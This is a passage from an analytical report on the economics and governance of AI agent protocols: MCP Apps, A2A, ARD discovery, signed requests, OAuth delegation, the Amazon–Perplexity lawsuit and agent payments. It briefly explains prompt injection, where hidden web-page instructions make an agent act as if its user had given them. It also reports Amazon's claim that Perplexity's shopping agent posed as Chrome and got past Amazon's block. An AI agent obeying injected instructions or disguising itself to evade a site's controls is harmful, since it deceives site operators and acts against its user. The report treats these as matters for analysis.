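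The main reply to the host-power argument is that a tool maker can serve many hosts. This does offer protection. Hydari and Muzaffar themselves advise firms not to depend on one host, and MCP makes that advice much easier to follow. But suppose a flight database gets 60% of its agent traffic from one host and 10% from each of four others. If the largest host stops choosing it, the database could lose that 60%, however well its server works with the other hosts. It recovers those customers only if they also use another host or are willing to switch, and switching is harder once a host has stored a lot about them.

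Chrome's history fits this. Chrome dropped an older feature that full-strength ad blockers need, but Firefox kept it, so Chrome users have to switch browsers to use one.

The tool maker's own assets probably matter more than the number of hosts it serves. Hydari and Muzaffar think firms are safest when they control something the AI needs and can't easily replace, such as a professional's signature or an official record. By that reasoning, a database that collects public fares is exposed, because several others can do the same job. A hotel is safer, since any host booking one of its rooms has to deal with the hotel or someone it has authorised.

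### How interactive interfaces joined the standard

Hosts and tool makers also care who controls what users see. MCP originally let servers send only text and data, so the host decided how everything looked. The hotel might prefer to show its own photographs and a room picker. An independent project, MCP-UI, developed a way to do this, which companies including Shopify adopted. In October 2025, OpenAI launched its Apps SDK, a kit for building interactive apps inside ChatGPT, with Booking.com and Expedia among the first partners. OpenAI built the kit on MCP and published the code. According to Asimov's Addendum, however, OpenAI also added host-side features that it had not documented well or intended for other hosts.

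Tool makers might then have had to build an interface twice. In November 2025, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP-UI proposed a shared extension called MCP Apps. Model Context Protocol (2025) cites the risk of fragmentation as a reason for the proposal. A server supplies a web page in advance, and the host displays it in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with limited permissions. When the traveller clicks a button, the page sends the host a request to act.

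Both sides seem to have made concessions in the design. Salomon, Yosef and Chafik (2025) explain in *MCP Apps* that the proposal replaced MCP-UI's message format and postponed its method of sending an interface along with each result. The proposal also rejected a "global API object", a set of functions that a host inserts into every page, such as `window.openai` in OpenAI's kit. But it links a tool to its page much as OpenAI's format did. The stated reasons, such as speed and easier security review, are all technical and plausible. Still, changes in both directions are what one would expect if no sponsor could impose its own design.

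The extension became official in January 2026. According to the announcement, a tool maker could now offer an interface in several hosts "without writing a single line of client-specific code". The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) reports that by April the extension worked in Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's VS Code and several other products. OpenAI now tells developers to use the shared fields first, and in July 2026 it deprecated one of its own fields in favour of the shared version.

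This shifted some control from the host to tool makers, since the hotel can now decide part of what the traveller sees. But the host can inspect the page beforehand, block it, and require her approval before a click triggers a tool. OpenAI also kept several features outside the standard, including ChatGPT's payment sheet, its file library and a way to save an interface's state. A tool maker that depends on these has to write extra code for ChatGPT or do without them elsewhere.

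Some of these features may be standardized too. In November 2026, MCP's maintainers published a draft extension that would give hosts and servers a shared way to exchange files, with the host responsible for getting the user's approval. They hope to finish it by the end of the year. They announced no similar draft for payment, where a host could earn a fee on every sale.

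## Agent-to-agent communication and discovery: A2A, its rivals and the directories

The Lisbon hotel could offer MCP tools for searching rooms and changing bookings, and let the traveller's host decide when to use them. With A2A, the hotel could instead run its own agent, which accepts a job from the traveller's agent and works out how to do it.

### A late arrival, step by step

In this exchange the traveller's agent is the client and the hotel's is the remote agent. The client first fetches the hotel's Agent Card. According to Rijo, the card gives the provider's name, the addresses where the agent accepts messages and instructions for signing in. It also describes the agent's "skills", the kinds of job it takes on, with example requests. The hotel writes the card, so the client has to rely on the hotel's own description of what the agent can do.

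The client then signs in and sends a message: the guest lands after midnight, and will the hotel hold her room? The hotel's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has its own ID and moves through a set of states:

- It starts as *submitted* and becomes *working*.
- It pauses as *input required* if the hotel's agent needs something, such as a flight number, or as *authorisation required* if it needs further credentials.
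- It ends as *completed*, *failed*, *cancelled* or *rejected*, and accepts no more messages after that.

Results come back as "artifacts", such as a new booking confirmation. The client can wait for them, check back later or ask for a notification. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the client can also open several related tasks for a larger job. For example, it could arrange an airport transfer while the hotel considers the late arrival.

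The hotel's agent sends the client only an offer to hold the room for €15, without explaining how it reached that answer. It may have checked how full the hotel was, what the guest spent last time and how often late guests don't turn up.

### Whom the hidden workings suit

An MCP server also hides its code, but each MCP tool usually does one narrow thing, so the host's model plans the work and every step is visible to the host. Under A2A, the remote agent plans the work, and its planning is hidden from the agent that called it.

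This suits the hotel, which would rather not show every travel agent its rules for charging late guests. Xiong and colleagues think the arrangement attracts companies that work with other organisations, because each can build its agent as it likes. The hotel could, for example, replace its whole reservation system without its clients noticing.

It probably suits large software vendors even better. Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were among the seven companies that Google listed as forming the A2A project in June 2025. They sell software that other companies use to manage customers, orders and repairs. If such a vendor offers only tools, someone else's model selects which records to look up and what to do next, and the vendor supplies only a database, which a competitor could replace. If it offers an agent, it keeps that work and can charge for a finished job. A2A therefore leaves more of the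 work with the supplier and less with the host than MCP does, which benefits suppliers.

A2A favours suppliers even though Google, which designed it, owns hosts of its own. One explanation is that Google needed suppliers to join. It announced A2A with more than 50 partners, including Atlassian, PayPal, Salesforce and SAP, and they would have had less reason to join if the protocol had exposed how their agents worked. Google also sells cloud services on which companies run agents, and those sales could grow whether hosts or suppliers do the planning.

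Xiong and colleagues warn that agents' hidden workings make it harder to find faults, check results and decide who is liable, and that companies will need fuller records than A2A guarantees. Suppose the hotel gives the room away at midnight although its agent marked the task as completed. The traveller's host has a record of the messages but not of the hotel's reasoning. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) found an official A2A extension that adds tracking numbers to messages, but nothing that would produce a tamper-evident log.

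Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, had a version of this problem inside their own firm. When three of the specialist agents that made up their assistant had to move to separate systems, they chose A2A over writing a new set of rules for each one. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that they would choose A2A again, but that it did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon owned the agents on both sides and could inspect any of them, whereas the traveller's host cannot inspect the hotel's agent.

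### What IBM gave up and what it received

IBM Research built its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) to run BeeAI, its open-source platform for agents. It released ACP in March 2025 and gave both to the Linux Foundation the same month. ACP merged into A2A that August.

Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that IBM had agreed to stop developing ACP, move its team's work to A2A and help ACP's users switch. Kate Blair led the work on ACP at IBM, and Todd Segal co-led the early development of A2A at Google. IBM had already rebuilt BeeAI on A2A. The repository for i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)* became read-only on 27 August, two days before the announcement.

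In return, Blair joined A2A's technical steering committee, making IBM the eighth company represented, after the seven that had formed the project. The A2A developers also opened the first proposals to add ACP features to A2A.

The seat fits the definition of a side payment, since IBM received it and gave up its own standard in the same agreement. It looks like a small one, though, because seven companies already had seats and IBM might have got one just by offering to help. IBM also had little to lose. ACP was five months old, and BeeAI, which IBM had built ACP to serve, kept running and could now work with agents from elsewhere. Holding out would have meant promoting ACP against Google, Microsoft, Amazon and four other large companies. In the two-firm game, IBM had a small private benefit *D* and a poor disagreement payoff *B*, so one would expect it to concede quickly even without a reward.

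In the 56K modem agreement, US Robotics endorsed the common standard after the other side accepted a good deal of its technology. The equivalent here would be ACP features in the finished A2A. Kang and Diponegoro credit ACP with set messages for proposing, rejecting and countering an offer, and they find no such structured exchange in A2A 1.0.1. If they are right, IBM's design had little influence on that part of A2A. However, they also date Google's transfer of A2A to 2026, a year too late, so their account of ACP needs checking against ACP's own documents. A2A's public change history would show how many of IBM's proposals the committee accepted.

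On this evidence, the deal was mostly a plain merger. IBM's seat could still become valuable if A2A becomes important and the committee starts making decisions that divide its members.

### AGNTCY and the Agent Network Protocol

Two other projects address parts of the same problem. One of them, AGNTCY, came from the network equipment company Cisco and is now a Linux Foundation project. The foundation describes it as infrastructure for groups of agents, with secure identity, messaging and monitoring, and says it works with both A2A and MCP. Branscombe says it also covers discovery. Cisco also helped form the A2A project, so it presumably sees AGNTCY as something companies would use alongside A2A.

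The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a more basic alternative. It uses decentralised identifiers, which are names that an agent can prove it controls with a cryptographic key instead of relying on a central register. Kang and Diponegoro explain that ANP passes messages through a network of agents without a central registry. This would prevent any company from charging for a listing or removing a competitor's, but it would also leave nobody able to remove a fraudulent hotel, so each client would need some other way to decide which agents to trust.

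Neither seems to have displaced A2A. Edwards compared downloads, code activity and ratings on GitHub in November 2026 and concluded that communication between agents has largely converged on A2A.

### Who supports A2A and who uses it

The Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A, reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 when Google launched the protocol. Edwards's comparison suggests that lists of supporters are a poor guide to adoption, because the most heavily announced protocols are often not the most widely used.

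Rijo reports that five of 22 AI firms use A2A, but his article also names seven companies that support it in their products: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP. The count of five must therefore come from a different list of companies or a stricter definition of use, and it means little unless we know which. The sample is also small, so even if the 22 were a random selection of AI firms, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. The figure is decent evidence that use is far from universal, but not that A2A has failed.

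Counting Agent Cards gives a more direct measure. APIs.io, a directory of software interfaces, looked for them at the standard address. It found cards from 421 providers, of which 258 passed all its checks. Another 36 were still at an old address where current clients won't look. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, which reports the results, concludes that "most published agent cards are not A2A", although 61% passed.

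Some of the failures may also be grading errors. APIs.io objects to cards that use a field called `supportedInterfaces`, yet Rijo lists that field among the main parts of a current card. Version 1.0 of A2A broke compatibility with earlier versions in several ways, so the directory may be judging some up-to-date cards by old rules. It also searches only for public cards from providers it already lists, so it misses agents like Eon's.

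The website veda.ng found 14 million monthly downloads of A2A's Python software kit in August 2026, compared with 328 million for MCP's. Automated systems account for many of these downloads, but that should affect both protocols, so the ratio of about 23 to 1 in MCP's favor is more informative than either total. The website also found only 803 downloads of a JavaScript version of A2A's kit, but it probably measured the wrong package, since the Linux Foundation lists JavaScript among the languages that A2A fully supports.

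A2A seems to lead a field that is still small, and its sponsors may have agreed easily because they had little business to divide yet.

### How an agent finds a hotel it has never heard of

A2A does not define a standard way to search for agents, so a traveller who asks for "a quiet hotel near the river that accepts late arrivals" needs a directory.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) splits this job into publishing and search. The hotel needs nobody's permission to publish a file on its own website that describes what its agent does. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes this as a reversal of the usual model, in which publishers submit entries to a registry. Any company can then collect these files and run a search service over them. The client contacts whichever result it prefers through A2A, MCP or whatever else that agent uses.

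*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) gives a technical reason for moving the search outside the model. Most models now choose a tool by reading every available tool's description, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. A separate search service can also use information that a short description leaves out, such as the publisher's identity, evidence of regulatory compliance, and how often others use the agent.

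Ranking puts the hotels in conflict in a way that the file format does not, because moving one hotel up the list moves another down. This is closer to dividing a fixed sum than to the battle of the sexes, a game in which both sides prefer an agreement to none.

ARD leaves ranking to each service. Its section on how a service processes a query is "informative", which in a standard means not binding. The functions that let outsiders explore or list everything in an index are optional. A hotel that stops receiving bookings might therefore be unable to tell whether a service has dropped it or ranked it fortieth.

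| Where the client looks | Who can list or remove the hotel's agent | Who decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's own Agent Card | The hotel | Nobody, as there is only one entry |
| GitHub's public catalogue | GitHub | GitHub |
| A company's private registry | The company | The company or its software supplier |
| A public ARD search service | The service, from the files it finds | The service |

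The sponsors defend this freedom. Jennifer Marsman, a Microsoft engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), expects many discovery services that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank. Microsoft argues that different users need different answers. A bank, for example, may want its agents to see only suppliers it has vetted. Microsoft also compares ARD to the internet's system for looking up addresses, in which an organisation can manage its own names and still reach everyone else's.

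This argument is good for the bank, which can choose its own discovery service, but weaker for the traveller, whose host will probably choose for her. It also assumes that many services will survive. If usage is a good signal for ranking, the service that handles the most searches will have the most data to rank with, and that alone could let it outgrow the others.

### Why the sponsors care

Several of ARD's sponsors have products that would benefit from it. Google announced the specification together with its own Agent Registry, a cloud product in which companies store, search for and control the agents that their staff may use. That product becomes more useful as more agents publish ARD files. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a search feature for its coding assistant on the same day as ARD. GoDaddy sells website addresses, and ARD requires each publisher to have one. A GoDaddy employee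 co-wrote an early draft, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), although the current version lists only the other three authors.

These interests don't make ARD a bad design. As Branscombe acknowledges, companies with experience of search and directories are the natural ones to write such a standard, even though they have "an obvious interest" in how it turns out. But GitHub's feature shows how an open format can lead to a closed list. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, wrote that it wanted open ecosystems and "Not walled catalogs", yet by default GitHub's tool searches a catalogue of public resources that GitHub curates. GitHub may have good reasons for checking what goes into the catalogue, since a malicious tool could damage a programmer's work, but it decides which tools its users find unless they replace the catalogue with a private registry of their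 own.

Google can also promote ARD in ways that few other companies can. Southern (2026), in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*, reports that Google has added a check for ARD to Lighthouse, its free tool for testing websites, and will bring it to Chrome and another testing service. Website owners often use these tools to find things to fix, so some will presumably add an ARD file because a Google test showed it was missing, before any agent has looked for one.

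API Evangelist found that the version 0.9 draft had no foundation, charter or working groups behind it, but did have nine public records of design decisions. Those records may show whether the sponsors rejected a rule on ranking, such as a duty to publish the ranking criteria.

### Layers or rivals?

Many developers of these protocols would object to calling the protocols rivals, and would point to the layered stack that Xiong and colleagues describe. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as vertical, connecting an agent to its own tools, and A2A as horizontal, connecting it to other agents. ARD is used to find an agent, and A2A or MCP then handles the communication.

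The sponsors' behaviour supports this view. Five of the seven companies that formed the A2A project also contributed to ARD. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support both A2A and MCP, which would be strange if they expected one to replace the other. IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry body, has built sample agents that use MCP for most work and A2A for conversational questions. The protocols fit together for a company that needs both kinds of connection.

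The hotel may not need both protocols. It could put its whole agent behind a single MCP tool called "help with a stay", which would hide the agent's planning as fully as A2A does. MCP servers can already request missing information, and Amazon has contributed an extension for long-running tasks, so the exchange about the late arrival could take place entirely through MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes a remote agent from a long-running tool because the remote agent controls its own work. That describes the program well, but the hotel can put such a program behind either protocol.

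A hotel that can afford only one connection would probably choose MCP because more hosts support it. A2A would lose that customer even though nobody had judged its design to be worse. Large vendors can afford both, so they may never notice that the two protocols compete.

The overlap is clearer in advertising. *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says* (Rijo, 2026) covers AAMP and AdCP, two sets of rules for agents that buy and sell advertisements. An advertising company that needs one of the 13 functions has to choose a version or build both. A diagram of layers might still show no conflict below AAMP and AdCP, because both can run on top of general protocols such as MCP.

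Registries overlap too. Amazon's cloud service has a registry where companies can search for agents, Google sells another, and AGNTCY offers its own approach to discovery. A shared format would let the hotel describe its agent once for all of them, but the registries would still compete to be the one that hosts consult.

Two of the companies that helped form the A2A project, one of them Amazon, are not among ARD's eleven contributors. Neither are OpenAI and Anthropic, which each own a major host. These companies may be waiting to see whether the draft succeeds, and any of them could adopt it later. But a company that already has its own directory, or that owns a large host and can decide which agents its users reach, has less to gain from a common way of finding agents than from a common way of talking to them.

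## Identity and payment: who vouches for an agent and who gets paid

Once the traveller's agent has found the hotel, the hotel has to decide how far to trust the agent. It will want answers to four questions before it changes a booking or takes money.

| What the hotel wants to know | Usual evidence | Who issues the evidence | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling | A name sent with the request | Nobody, since any program can send any name | The hotel, or a company that filters its traffic |
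| Which company runs it | A digital signature on the request | The company itself | The hotel, or a company that filters its traffic |
| Which guest it acts for | A sign-in to the guest's account | The hotel, or an identity provider such as Google or Apple | The hotel |
| What she allowed | A token that lists permissions | The hotel, once she approves | The hotel |

Model companies that own hosts hold the signing key for the second row and choose how much to tell the hotel about the guest. Governments play a small part so far, although a state-issued digital identity could support the sign-in.

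### A signed web request

Programs traditionally send a line of text naming the software, called a "user-agent string", with every web request. A thief's program can use the name of ChatGPT's agent, and an agent can use the name of an ordinary browser. Websites also check a request's network address, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, where unrelated customers may share addresses.

Web Bot Auth adds a signature that other programs can't forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

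1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. It signs each request with the private key and adds a header, `Signature-Agent`, that shows where to find the directory.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and expires after a set time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires. It proves that the request came from someone who holds that company's key, but not which AI model is being used or that any guest asked for the booking. When Cloudflare described how customers of an Amazon agent service could sign their own requests, it said that the method does not identify individual users.

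The signature's layout looks like nearly pure coordination. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and neither company obviously gains more than the other from the choice of a header's name. Meunier and Major's draft became a working document of an IETF group on 1 September 2026.

The private benefit comes from deciding which signatures count. Any website can check a signature without permission, but many leave the job to a content network, a company that carries traffic between a website and its visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare, one of the largest, serves roughly a fifth of all websites. Its instructions for signing requests include registering the key directory with Cloudflare, which the signature itself doesn't require.

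Registration can lead to "Verified" status. To qualify, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an agent must identify itself honestly and must not behave abusively. Avoiding abuse includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests, obeying a site's instructions to automated visitors and not evading the owner's preferences. These rules are sensible for a program that copies whole websites, but they fit less well when a customer sends an agent to buy one suitcase and the shop would rather deal with her directly.

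Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category called "signed agents" for software that an end user directs and that complies with a Cloudflare policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators have to apply, meet a minimum volume of traffic and lose their listing if their agents become inactive. It calls the programme both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping, which seems fair. If websites turned away unlisted agents, new operators in particular could struggle to get the traffic they need to be listed.

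Cloudflare has proposed a registry format that would let anyone publish a list of agents for websites to import. The format would weaken Cloudflare's control if websites used other people's lists, but most would probably keep the default.

### What identification can and can't prevent

Security is a good reason to use signatures. They let a hotel recognise each operator, so it can limit how many requests that operator makes, trace a suspicious booking to a company with an address, and block one misbehaving agent without blocking the rest. Without signatures, the hotel has to guess which agents to trust, and a wrong guess means letting in a fraudster or turning away a real customer.

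Signatures do little against an agent that someone has tricked. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent's next request still carries a valid signature, which might help the hotel learn afterwards whose agent caused the damage.

The same signature also makes an agent easy to exclude, and some visitors have good reasons not to identify themselves. A researcher checking whether a shop charges some customers more, for example, may need software that the shop can't recognise. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a legal brief that warns that a broad reading of computer crime law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. The brief concerns the law rather than signatures, but websites could create a similar problem by admitting only software they recognise.

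### A delegated token, and where it stops

OAuth deals with the traveller and her permissions. When she wants her agent to change an existing booking, her host sends her to the hotel's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants. She signs in there, so the host never sees her password. If she approves the list, the hotel gives the host an access token, which stands for her permission and might expire after an hour. The host attaches the token to each request, and the hotel checks that the request falls within what she approved.

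The token already omits part of what she authorized. It may allow the agent to "change reservations", but it usually doesn't include her €700 limit for the whole trip. Only the host has that limit, and the hotel has to assume that the host will enforce it.

OAuth also lets the hotel decide which hosts may ask for a token at all, and the guest can't approve a host that the hotel refuses. She could get round this by giving the agent her password or letting it work in a browser where she has already signed in, and the hotel would then see what looks like an ordinary guest.

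More goes missing when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the traveller lets the hotel arrange an airport transfer for up to €50, and the hotel's agent asks a taxi firm's agent for a car. The hotel's agent has three ways to show its authority:

- It could forward the traveller's token. But the hotel issued that token for its own systems, so a careful taxi firm would reject it. A careless or dishonest one could use it to change her hotel booking.
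- It could use the hotel's own account with the taxi firm. This works, but the taxi firm sees only the hotel. It doesn't know who the passenger is or that she set a limit, and its records can't later show that she agreed to anything.
- It could exchange her token for a new one that names both her and the hotel's agent and covers only the taxi.

The IETF published a standard for the third method in 2020. Its tokens can record a chain of programs, but the standard allows the taxi firm to base its decision only on the traveller and the program now calling. The earlier programs are listed for information. The exchange also needs an issuer that the taxi firm trusts. That is easy to arrange inside a single company, but a Lisbon taxi firm has no particular reason to trust a token from a hotel's computer or a host in California.

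A shared identity provider could fill this gap. It would then be in a strong position, because it would see which agents act for which people and could withdraw recognition from an agent everywhere at once. Google, Apple, Microsoft, the banks and the card networks could each do the job. They might easily agree on a token format but still disagree about whose tokens everyone should accept.

### Amazon against Perplexity

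A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, shows what happens when the two sides can't agree on identification. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer, where she has signed in.

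Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet agent to identify itself through its user-agent string, and Perplexity declined. Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, set out the company's case in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive. Kaba wrote that Perplexity had agreed in November 2024 to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent there, labelled as Google Chrome, and blocked it. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that got past the block within 24 hours. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string.

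Kaba defended Amazon's demand by citing reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and complained that the agent might miss the best price or fail to offer to add an item to an existing delivery. He also wrote that transparency protects a service's right to "monitor AI agents and restrict conduct" that harms the shopping experience, customers' trust or their data. So Amazon was asking Perplexity for the information it would need to block Comet.

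In a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity called the demand bullying and a threat to users' choice of assistant. In court it compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without Apple being treated as a visitor to the shop. It also attributed Amazon's objection to advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's pages (Country News, *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it would have a lot to lose if agents did the browsing. It also has its own AI shopping products.

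Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, after indicating that the decision was close. The appeals court suspended that order and then, on 4 August, cancelled it.

The appeals court decided the case on the meaning of "accesses" in the federal law against accessing a computer without authorisation. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. For the technical facts, he relied on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), supported by digital rights groups and the browser maker Mozilla, which explains that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading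 of the law might make ordinary customers criminals for using such a tool.

He also gave little weight to Amazon's evidence of harm. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This doesn't show shopping agents are safe, since Perplexity said it had fixed the weaknesses and the court had only a short preliminary record.

The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers, and whether it could be liable under other laws. An agent that browses from its operator's own servers would be a different case. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

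Amazon took up that option. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. As of late September, no court order kept Comet out of Amazon's store, and Amazon was still trying to get one.

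### Would a signature have settled it?

If Comet had signed its requests, Amazon would not have had to spend staff time working out which visitors were agents, and nobody could have accused Perplexity of disguising its agent. Comet would have needed a slightly different design from most signed agents. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key shared by every copy of a browser would soon leak. Perplexity would have had to give each copy its own key or sign requests centrally, and a court might treat central signing as a sign of greater control.

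Signatures would leave open the larger question of whether a customer may send an agent into a shop that doesn't want it, and they would help Amazon more than Perplexity. As long as Amazon can't tell Comet from Chrome, Comet's users can shop there whether or not the companies reach an agreement. Perplexity is in the position of Krasner's broadcaster near a border. Once Comet signs its requests, Amazon can shut it out in seconds, so Perplexity's disagreement payoff *B* falls and Amazon's rises. Perplexity would be giving up its best bargaining chip for nothing unless Amazon made a promise in exchange, such as admitting any agent that met published security rules.

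Amazon argues that agents should get a service's consent before using it. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords.

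The comparison with delivery apps is partly fair, because customers blame the restaurant when a courier it never hired delivers cold food. But a shopper might compare her agent to a friend she sends out with a shopping list, and shops don't usually turn such a friend away for ignoring the displays.

We can judge how much of Amazon's objection concerns disguise by how it treats agents that identify themselves. ChatGPT's cloud-based agent has signed its web requests since 2025. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. If Amazon blocks signed agents with good security records, it presumably wants control over who shops there, and only partly for security. If it admits them on published terms, its complaint about Perplexity's methods becomes more convincing.

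### Four ways to pay

The merchant of record is the company that legally makes the sale. Its name appears on the card statement, and it handles refunds, sales tax and complaints. Hosts have mostly left this role to the shop. This suits both sides because the shop keeps its customer and the host avoids responsibility for broken goods.

The payment protocols differ in what they handle. The Agentic Commerce Protocol and UCP carry an order from the host to the shop, and AP2 adds a "mandate", a signed record of what the customer authorised. The card networks' schemes let a shop check that an agent is approved and has the cardholder's consent to use the card. With x402, an agent usually pays from a digital wallet in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar.

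| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP with AP2 | Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | x402 with a stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant of record | The shop | The shop | The shop | Whoever sells, though the protocol assigns no such role |
| Who holds customer data | The shop has the order, and the host has the conversation | The shop has the order, and the host has the conversation | The shop has the order, and the network can also see which agent paid | The seller sees a wallet address, and the payment is public |
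| Who usually bears card fraud or theft | The shop, or the bank if it verified the buyer | As for the payment method she used | The shop or the bank, under the network's rules | The buyer, because transfers are final |
| Who charges | The payment processor, and sometimes the host | The payment processor | The bank and the network, through the processor | The service that checks and settles the payment |

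Visa's scheme combines identity and payment. It builds on Web Bot Auth, but Visa keeps the directory of approved agents' keys. A shop that relies on the directory no longer has to investigate every new agent, which could save small shops a lot of trouble. It also means Visa can decide which agents to endorse. An agent it leaves out might still pay with an ordinary card number, but the shop's fraud filters would be more likely to block it.

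### One $100 suitcase

Suppose a customer in Chicago asks her agent to buy a $100 suitcase from an American shop. The amounts below use US list prices from early 2026, and large shops negotiate lower prices.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the host sends the shop the item and the delivery address, and the shop returns a total. When the customer approves, Stripe creates a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The host passes the token to the shop without sharing the customer's card number. The shop then charges the token through its payment processor and sends the item.

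Stripe's standard price for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $3.20 on a $100 sale, which leaves the shop $96.80. Usually about $2 of the fee goes to the bank that issued the card and a smaller amount goes to the card network, and Stripe keeps the rest. The shop would pay the same fee for a sale on its own website.

The host's fee was new. Press reports in January 2026 said that OpenAI would charge Shopify's merchants 4% on sales inside ChatGPT. On a $100 sale, that fee would be $4, more than everyone in the card system receives combined, and would cut the shop's receipts to $92.80. OpenAI has since moved most checkouts back to merchants' own sites, so few shops now face such a charge.

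With x402, the shop's server responds to the order with a price and its wallet address. The agent signs a transfer of 100 digital dollars. A service called a "facilitator", which handles the blockchain for the shop, checks the signature and completes the payment. Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month.

| | Card, with no host fee | Card, with a 4% host fee | x402 through Coinbase |
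|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor or facilitator | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.001 |
| Host | None | $4.00 | None |
| The shop receives | $96.80 | $92.80 | Just under $100 |
| If the suitcase never arrives | The customer can dispute the charge through her bank | The same | The customer has to persuade the shop to refund her |

The difference is smaller than it looks. The customer first needs stablecoins, and buying them with a card can cost her more than the shop saves. The shop may also want ordinary dollars, and Stripe charges 1.5%, or $1.50 on a $100 sale, to accept a stablecoin and pay the shop in dollars.

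The card fee also pays for some protection. If the shop passed the whole $3.20 saving on to the customer, she would come out ahead on average only if her chance of losing the full $100 was below about 3.2%. She could safely assume that about a shop she knows, but not about a stranger her agent found an hour ago. If the shop kept the saving, as the southern railways mostly did, she would take on the risk for nothing.

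People use x402 for very small payments, a market that cards hardly serve because fees would take most of the money. The average x402 payment before its foundation launched was 32 cents. At Stripe's standard price, a card payment of that size would cost the seller 31 cents in fees, leaving one cent.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Card rules distinguish purchases the customer authorised from those she didn't. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and banks often charge nothing. When a thief uses a card online, the shop usually loses the payment and the goods, and at Stripe it also pays a $15 dispute fee. If the bank verified the buyer, the bank takes the loss instead.

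An agent's mistake fits neither category well. Suppose the customer asked for a cabin-sized suitcase and the agent bought one two inches too long. She authorised the agent to buy a suitcase, the shop sold what the agent ordered, and her bank processed a valid payment.

An AP2 mandate would help establish what happened. If the customer signed an instruction stating the maximum size, the mandate would show that the host's agent broke that instruction. If she asked for "a small suitcase", the shop could point to her approval of the final order. Better evidence should make disputes cheaper to resolve, so all sides have a reason to want a common format.

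The mandate still doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and this could matter as much as the fees. If that happened in 2% of $100 purchases and somebody lost the full price each time, the average cost would be $2 a purchase, about what the customer's bank earns. Returns would lower that figure, although someone has to pay for those too. Shops would like the host to cover these losses, while hosts would presumably prefer to treat the order as the customer's own. Since the card rules bind banks and merchants, a host that never touches the money may owe nothing under them. The FIDO Alliance's work on AP2 could standardise the evidence while the card networks, which take part in that work, continue to write the rules about losses.

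### What the choice of protocol is worth

Anyone may use the text of the Agentic Commerce Protocol without paying OpenAI or Stripe. A host charges shops for access to its users, and it could charge the same 4% fee under Google's protocol or any other. A shop that added a second checkout protocol would therefore still pay the fee unless its customers also moved to another host.

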